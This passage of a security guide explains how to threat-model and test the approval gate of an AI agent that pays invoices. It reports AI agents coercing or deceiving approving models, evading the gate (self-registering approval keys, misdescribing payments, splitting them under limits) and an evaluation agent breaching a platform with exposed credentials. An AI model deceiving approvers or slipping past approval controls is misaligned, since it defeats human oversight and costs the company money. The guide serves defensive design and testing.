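Without rotation they would succeed every time. The gate has to keep the same pair of approvers when a bill is resubmitted, or Carl could withdraw and resubmit the request until he gets a pair he wants. Any exception for an absent approver, such as one on holiday, also gives the thieves a way to choose who approves the bill.

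Audits happen later but can draw on more evidence. ACFE found that surprise audits, management reviews and active data monitoring were each associated with reductions of 44% to 55% in the cost and duration of frauds. Well-run companies may have these controls and also suffer less fraud for other reasons, so the true effect could be smaller. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees and almost a third from customers and vendors, so a supplier who hasn't been paid needs a contact other than Carl.

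### An approver and whoever runs the agent

Suppose Carl's partner is the engineer who runs the agent. How bad this is depends on what the engineer can change.

If the engineer controls only the agent and the orchestrator, Carl still needs Ana or Ben. The engineer can improve Carl's odds by timing the requests or dropping warnings, as any compromised orchestrator could. A higher k and a display that the engineer can't alter both help.

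An engineer who also controls the gate does not need Carl, because the engineer can remove the approval rule, register extra phones, shorten the delay or rig the random draw. Raising k from two to three does not help, since the engineer controls the component that checks it. The company then needs the bank to enforce the delay and the cap, with someone other than the engineer administering them, and the auditor needs statements directly from the bank.

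*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* both assume that the attacker can't change the gate. That assumption is reasonable when the attacker is a software agent but less safe when the attacker is an employee, because some employee always has the administrator password.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) brings part of the collusion problem into scope by identifying which agents could do harm together, whether or not they intend to. Its test uses a graph with an arrow wherever one agent can influence another by more than some threshold θ. The test then flags distinct agents whose separate permissions would be dangerous in combination. A more cautious analyst can lower θ, which can only add arrows, so any group already flagged stays flagged.

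The company could apply the test to people as well as software. It would flag an engineer who can edit supplier records and works closely with an approver, even if both are honest. That makes it useful for deciding who should hold which permission. It can't show that a crime has taken place, and in an office of eight people it might flag nearly everyone.

The same analysis matters if one of the approvers is a model. Whoever runs the invoice agent may also run the model that approves its payments. Collusion then requires no secret agreement, because one person can write both prompts.

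### An approver under threat from an outsider

Moyo reports that criminals attack cryptocurrency holders partly because transfers are almost instant and irreversible. A delay takes away that advantage. Tom's Hardware lists time-delay locks among the defences holders now use, along with decoy wallets and hardware wallets with duress features, but gives no evidence of how well any of them works.

Somebody besides the victim has to be able to cancel the payment, since an attacker who can force Ana to approve it can also force her not to cancel it. An attacker who discovers the delay only after taking Ana hostage may hold her until the money arrives. The delay protects her best if criminals know about it beforehand, so the company should announce it. A published cap also helps by making the crime less worthwhile.

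Raising k, the number of approvals required, forces the attacker to threaten more people, perhaps in different cities. But adding approvers also gives the attacker more families to threaten, and the attacker will target approvers who live alone.

A duress signal lets Ana raise an alarm while seeming to comply. She has a normal PIN and a panic PIN. If she enters the panic PIN, her phone shows the usual confirmation, but the gate blocks the payment and alerts security.

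*Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) showed that this two-password arrangement is secure only under narrow assumptions. An attacker who knows about it can make Ana approve a second time with a different PIN, or demand both PINs and pick one at random, with an even chance of using the real one. Extra panic PINs lower that chance but are harder to remember under stress.

Research on voting has gone furthest with this problem. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) calls a voting system coercion-resistant if a coercer can't determine whether the voter obeyed. In its scheme, each voter holds a secret credential and can hand the coercer a fake one. The system accepts a ballot cast with the fake credential and later removes it from the count without revealing which ballots it removed. The voter casts the real vote at another time, so the scheme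 needs at least one moment when the coercer isn't watching.

Payments can't fully achieve this. A coercer can't see the effect of a single vote in a total, but an attacker can see whether a payment has reached their account, and if it hasn't, they know something went wrong. The company can at best delay that discovery. If every payment above $5,000 waits a day, the attacker can't tell a blocked payment from an honest one during that day, which gives the police some time. The duress signal depends on this delay, because without it the attacker could check the account within minutes, with Ana still in the room.

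Protecting against coercion also conflicts with the signed records that auditors want. If anyone can verify Ana's approval, so can the person threatening her. A panic approval therefore has to pass the same verification, and only the gate can detect that it means the opposite. An auditor who later found the signature would need the gate's private record to learn that she had asked for help.

### An approver under pressure from a superior

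In what is probably the most ordinary case, the finance director tells Ana that a supplier is furious, that the paperwork will follow, and that she is holding everyone up. The director may not threaten her, but she has a pay review in three weeks.

In ACFE's figures, the median loss was $475,000 when an owner or executive committed the fraud and $50,000 when an employee did. Senior people's greater access explains some of that gap, so the gap doesn't measure pressure on subordinates.

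A higher k achieves little if Ana, Ben and Carl all report to the director. The gate requires separate people to approve, but the director can persuade or pressure all three in one conversation. Rotating requests among them only changes whom the director talks to first. One approver from outside the department, such as an outside accountant whose contract the director can't end, protects the company better.

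The delay and the cap also help only if the director can't waive them, so the board or the bank has to control the settings. Directors sometimes have good reasons for urgency, and a company that never allowed exceptions would pay some bills late. The company can let the director request an exception but require somebody else to approve it.

A duress signal works better here than in a kidnapping, because nobody is watching Ana use her phone. It could be a button that approves the payment and privately tells the accountant that she objects. But in a department of three, the director may guess who pressed it, and people who expect that won't trust the button enough to use it.

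Pressure can also affect approvers that are models. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one agent seek another's approval for requests that the second had grounds to reject, such as code with a known vulnerability. They instructed some requesting agents to coerce the approver and gave them tools that could disrupt its work or put a named person at risk of harm. Pooled across three kinds of review, the approval rate rose by 15 percentage points in runs where the agent attempted coercion and otherwise followed its instructions, and by about 6 points across all runs with instructions to coerce. Deception raised the rate by 36 and 31 points on the same two measures.

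Part of each increase may come from persistence, since a coercing agent could try again after a refusal, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision. The threats never appeared as a reason in the approving models' explanations, so an auditor who read only those explanations would have found no sign of coercion. A trusted display that leaves out the agent's own explanation would reduce coercion, because the agent would have nowhere to write a threat.

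### How to word an exclusion

If a company writes "Insider threats are out of scope" in its threat model, a reader can't tell whether that includes a blackmailed approver, a dishonest engineer or a careless clerk, or whether anybody is dealing with these threats.

A useful exclusion names the case, gives the reason, assigns the case to somebody else, and identifies what would reveal it. For bad approvals, the company could replace its sentence with this:

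| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| The case | Two of the three approvers knowingly consent to a payment that the company does not owe, because they want the money, because an outsider has threatened them, or because a superior has pressed them. |
| The reason | The gate releases a payment above the limits when it has two valid signatures. It cannot determine why an approver signed. |
| Who handles it | The bank holds these payments for one working day and refuses more than $50,000 of them in any seven days. It notifies all three approvers and the outside accountant, and any of them can cancel. Only the board can change these settings. |
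| What would reveal it | Each month the accountant compares every such payment with the purchase order and the delivery record, using statements from the bank. Suppliers and staff can report concerns to the accountant directly. |

The engineer is deliberately left out of the wording. An engineer who can rewrite the gate doesn't need a bad approval, so the company would cover that case in a separate entry with the trusted parts. The third row also has to describe controls that exist, which means that the bank offers a one-day hold and the accountant has agreed to read the notices.

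Writing the exclusion this way lets the board work out how much loss it is accepting. If nobody cancels anything, two colluding approvers could take $50,000 on each of the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a 31-day month, for a total of $250,000 before the accountant's monthly check.

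## Writing the threat model down and testing it

The board's estimate of $250,000 is correct only if the bank actually prevents the larger payments from totaling more than $50,000 in any seven days. Every other line of the threat model depends on something the company can check. Putting the lines on one page makes it easier to see what needs checking and which lines are inconsistent with each other.

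### The invoice company's threat model on one page

Suppose the company has adopted most of the measures described so far. Approvers sign on their own phones, the gate compares every payee with finance's record of checked accounts, and the bank holds the larger payments for a working day.

| Line | Entry | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Every payment goes to an account that finance has checked, for a bill that the company has not already paid. It is either within the limits ($5,000 each, $10,000 a day) or has signatures from two of the three approvers for that exact payment. | Bank statements that match the gate's records, and attack tests that fail |
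| Trusted parts | The gate and its machine; the policy; the executor, payment tool and bank credentials; finance's account record; the daily total and the list of paid bills; the page that shows payments to approvers; the process for registering phones; the bank; the engineers who can change any of these | A named owner and a dated review for each |
| Attacker's powers | Writes anything the agent reads, chooses every proposal, owns the orchestrator, and controls one approver and that approver's phone | Attempts to reach the trusted parts from each of those positions |
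| Exclusions | Two approvers who knowingly sign a bad payment; false bills within the limits from accounts on the record; lost or late invoices; mistakes in the policy | Written agreement from whoever handles each case |

The guarantee depends on what the attacker controls:

| Attacker controls | Does the property hold? | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Yes | Have up to $10,000 a day paid to accounts on finance's record |
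| The orchestrator | Yes | The same, and also delay, drop or leak invoices |
| One approver | Yes | Leak requests, and get a bad payment approved if one colleague makes a mistake |
| Two approvers | Only on paper | Take up to $100,000 in a five-day week |
| The gate or the executor | No | Take the same amount without any approver's help |

Two details are easy to get wrong. Changes to finance's record must need two approvers, as large payments do. If Carl could add an account alone, he could add an accomplice's, send the agent invoices for $5,000 and collect $10,000 a day without a single signature. The bank must also keep its own count of the smaller payments. If it checked only the size of each payment, anyone with the executor's credentials could send $5,000 payments until the account was empty.

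If nobody cancels anything, the $100,000 is five days of smaller payments at $10,000 a day, plus the bank's $50,000 cap on larger ones. Two dishonest approvers can take the smaller payments too, because together they can add an account to the record. The board's $250,000 included only the larger payments, so the loss in a month could be almost twice that.

Different lines of the threat model need different kinds of evidence. A proof can show that a signature for one payment can't release another, but only a test on the real network can show that the agent has no other route to the bank. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* states that its guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts each action before it takes effect and the facts the policy relies on are true. The company can test the first condition by trying to get around the gate and the second by comparing the account record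 with what suppliers confirm by phone.

To check the policy, the company can ask the finance director how the gate should handle specific payments, such as one to a familiar supplier's new account, and compare each answer with the gate's decision.

### Removing one assumption at a time

A list of trusted parts may include some that don't matter and omit others that do. One way to check is to remove a single assumption, keep everything else the same and look for an attack. *Approve What, Exactly?* does this for ASU, its approval gateway, using Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols. Tamarin takes rules for what each party can do and a statement that should always be true, then searches for a proof that the statement holds for any number of sessions or an attack that breaks it.

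The attacker in this model is the agent. It chooses every action and every explanation, sees all of the gateway's replies and the phone's signatures, and can send any message it is able to construct. It can't forge a signature or find two actions with the same hash. The proof also relies on three hypotheses:

- **H1:** The approver decides from the trusted display and not from the agent's explanation.
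- **H2:** Enrolment is closed, so only the owner of a phone can register the first key for a user.
- **H3:** The page that shows the action is honest, so the action on the screen is the one the phone signs.

The main statement has this form, where Δ is the exact action and id is the reference number of the approval:

H1 ∧ H2 ∧ H3 ⟹ (if Δ runs under id, the approver approved Δ for id beforehand).

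Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin to check 53 statements across seven models, one of ASU and six of weaker designs. Tamarin gave the expected answer every time. For the weaker designs, and for versions of the ASU statements with one hypothesis removed, they expected it to find attacks rather than proofs.

| Hypothesis removed | Attack that Tamarin found | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The approver decides from the trusted display | The agent describes a payment of 500 to the attacker as "send 5 to alice", and the approver believes it | The phone signed the hash of the real payment |
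| Enrolment is closed | The agent registers its own key for a user who has none, then approves its own actions | Each approval still works only once |
| The page is honest | The page shows one action and has the phone sign another | An outsider can still verify which hash the phone signed |

Each hypothesis is therefore necessary, and the company should keep the matching lines on its page. The attacks also show what to watch for, such as the registration of a new key.

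The weaker designs provide a similar check on ASU's mechanisms. When an approval stayed valid after use, only the single-use statement failed. When a secret key shared with the gateway replaced the phone's signature, the only failure was that an outsider could no longer verify who had approved the action.

A proof can also succeed only because the model's rules accidentally prevent every action from running, which makes the statement "no unapproved action runs" true but useless. To rule this out, the team used Tamarin to confirm that actions can run when all three hypotheses hold.

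The invoice company can do the same exercise on paper. Without a reliable list of paid bills, the agent can propose the same $3,000 payment twice on one day and the gate will allow both. Without an accurate account record, the attacker collects $10,000 a day. If the gate keeps its own running total, nobody would find an attack that needs a false activity log, so the threat model doesn't have to assume the log is accurate. But failing to find an attack on paper is weaker evidence than a proof, because the people looking may have missed one.

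### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers a model of ASU, not the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python, so a programming mistake could break the guarantee without affecting the proof. The model also assumes that two different actions never look the same on the approver's screen. An automated test checks this in the real software, but it can't cover every possible action.

The model has one approver for each action, so it can't be used to check whether the company's gate counts two approvals correctly. It also leaves out expiry times and any free text that a standing approval lets the agent change. Its main statement covers only actions that needed an approval, so it doesn't apply to payments within the limits.

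The hypothesis about the trusted display is about how people behave, and Tamarin can only show what happens if it is false. The company has to find out separately whether Ana reads the screen.

A full run takes about three minutes, so a team that maintains such a model can repeat the proof after every design change. For a company this size, building the model is probably not worthwhile. It would spend its money better by buying a gateway with a published proof and concentrating on tests.

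### Testing the system that actually runs

The company should start by replacing the model with a program that can propose any action. The program gets the agent's permissions and network access, then requests payments that a sensible model never would: $5,000.01 without approval, a third $5,000 payment in one day, two payments at the same instant, a negative amount, or a payment that uses an old approval with a new account number. It should also propose a kind of action that no rule mentions. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the system's default applies to such cases, so a default of "allow" would let the action through.

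*Approve What, Exactly?* used scripts to simulate a fully compromised agent in 27,108 trials. In one scenario, the script split a large payment into small pieces. The attack succeeded every time when the policy had no limit on the total, and never when it had one.

If N random proposals cause no unauthorised payment, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate for proposals of that kind is below about 3/N. For 3,000 trials, that is 0.1%. However, this is weak evidence of safety against a deliberate attacker, who needs only one proposal that always works, which the random trials may never have included.

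Test results should come from the service that carries out the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* counted an attack as successful only if it appeared in the simulated service's own ledger, whatever the agent reported. The company can use a test account at its bank and compare each payment that arrives with the property on its page. This comparison will reveal a payment that the agent denies making or one that the executor sent twice.

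Attackers in the tests also need to adapt. *Approve What, Exactly?* used scripted attackers with one technique per scenario, and acknowledges that an attacker who tried everything might find new attacks on ASU. The company should give its testers the policy and the code, tell them why each attempt failed, and let them combine methods. A tester who plays both Carl and the sender of a convincing invoice may succeed where either role alone would fail. The test report should include the number of attempts and the number of different methods used.

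The approvers need testing too. The company can occasionally send them a fake bad payment, using a version of the gate that can't release money, and count how often they refuse it. It should tell staff about these tests beforehand, or the first person to fail may reasonably feel tricked.

A gate that refuses everything would pass every attack test, so the company must also measure how much legitimate work the gate blocks. It can replay the past three months of genuine invoices and count how many the gate refuses, how many it sends to finance and how many it makes late. ASU blocked none of the 97 legitimate tasks in AgentDojo and averaged 0.75 approval requests per task, although its approvers were simulated.

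The number of approval requests affects security as well as convenience. In a simulation where each request made the approver more likely to agree to the next, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the policy required approval for every action and 62% when it required none. Requiring approval only for amounts and new payees gave 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that the policy allowed without approval. The ranking of these policies depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, so the company can't use these figures to choose a policy without measuring fatigue in its own staff.

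Finally, the company should repeat the tests whenever a tool, an approver or the policy changes, because an upgrade may not fix a known flaw. An earlier study had reported that versions of the agent library Agno up to 3.0.9 let somebody change an action after its approval. When Kodathala and colleagues ran the same test on 3.0.10 and 3.1.3 in their audit, the attack still worked on both. A customer who relied on the version range in the earlier study would have upgraded and thought the problem was solved. Version 3.1.3 had fixed a different flaw, in which repeating an approved call ran it twice, but restoring an earlier saved state could still make the call run twice.

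Switching to a new model doesn't affect the guarantee about payments, but it could change how many bad proposals reach finance, so the company should measure that number again.

### Common faults and their signs

| Fault | Sign | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach a credential | The bank statement shows a payment that the gate never recorded | Log in as the agent and look for keys, tokens and open bank sessions |
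| Approvals happen on the agent's machine or in its chat | An approval arrives while every approver's phone is off | Switch off the phones and request a large payment |
| The agent can edit the policy | Its account can write to something that the gate reads | As the agent, try to change the limits, the account record and the list of approvers |
| The gate checks permissions only once | A withdrawn permission still works in an open session | Withdraw a permission and try again without restarting |
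| The guarantee is about the model's behaviour | The claim begins "The agent will never..." | Replace the model with a program and see whether the claim survives |

SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's evaluation agents used exposed credentials to compromise Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Agent-side approvals are common because they are convenient to build. Many agent libraries run the approval function inside the agent's own process, where any code that takes over the agent can also supply the approver's answer. The wrong person can also give the approval without any such code. *Approve What, Exactly?* describes a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which testers attacked working agents. An agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, then asked again to be safe. Both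 answers came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an invented example of a system that checks permissions only once. A customer-support agent relies on permission decisions that its software stored at start-up, so an attacker who compromises a scheduling component can use account-management functions that should require a fresh check for every request.

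A guarantee about the model is the hardest of these faults to notice, because it may hold in every test even if only the model's good behaviour protects the bank account.

### Checking the page against published guidance

Official and industry guidance can help the company find lines missing from its page. The documents below cannot replace the page, because they list risks and good practices but not this company's promises.

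The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is the most detailed. It groups risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. In one scenario, similar to the invoice company's, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, e-mail and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool and uses the agent's access to approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

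Several of the guidance's recommendations match the page. People who design or run the system decide when an action needs approval, and agents can't change their own privileges or write to the logs. But the guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that lets an agent pay invoices departs from that advice and should record its reasons.

The guidance doesn't address how many approvers an attacker would have to compromise, or require each approval to cover only the exact action the approver saw. For moderate-stakes actions, it recommends approval by several agents, without addressing whether they share a model or read the same evidence. A company could follow that recommendation with three copies of one model and gain very little protection.

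*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that develop leading AI models. It covers prompt injection, poisoned memory and compromised tools, and divides the defences among the model, the system around it, the software that runs the agent, and its tools. It recommends fixed controls outside the agent's reasoning, which supports the decision to put the guarantee in the gate. It also warns that approval requests that people click through may create an "illusion of oversight", but it doesn't discuss compromised or colluding approvers. It notes that many agent security problems have no standard tests, so the company can't just ask a vendor for a passing score.

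OWASP, a community project on software security, published the 2026 edition of its list of security risks for agents in December 2025, with help from more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* names six entries: Agent Goal Hijack, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, Unexpected Code Execution, Memory & Context Poisoning, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. These entries are useful for listing the attacker's powers, and the last one fits the deceived approver. None of the six names suggests an approver who is dishonest or under threat. A company could also address every entry without writing down a property that a test could disprove. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a newer guide for builders, covers access controls, protection while the agent runs, and testing.

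MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends it for threat modelling. In May 2026, however, the directorate warned that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications focus on weaknesses in the models and may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP has since updated its list. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that the 2026 edition moved excessive agency (giving a system more power than its task needs) from sixth place to third.

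NIST, the US standards body, offers less to check against. It asked for public comments on securing agents in January 2026, according to CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*. ExecutiveGov reports that it then set up an initiative on agent standards, open protocols, and research into security and identity, with guidance to follow. Neither announcement contains controls. The Frontier Model Forum still recommends NIST's general security frameworks for the infrastructure around an agent, which for this company means the machine the gate runs on and the network, but they don't cover how the gate should treat a model's proposal.

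The company's page has two omissions when compared with these documents. The Frontier Model Forum lists three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The invoice agent has all three if it can send e-mail, since it reads strangers' messages and sees suppliers' prices and account numbers. But the property on the page protects only payments. The company can restrict outgoing mail to addresses that finance has checked, or add leaks to the exclusions and name somebody to deal with them.

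The page's other omission is a plan for responding once an attack starts. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends preparing and testing a response to a compromised agent, but the page doesn't assign anyone to switch the agent off. Up to $10,000 a day is at risk even when the gate works, so the page should name someone who can revoke the executor's credentials, and a deputy for when that person is away.
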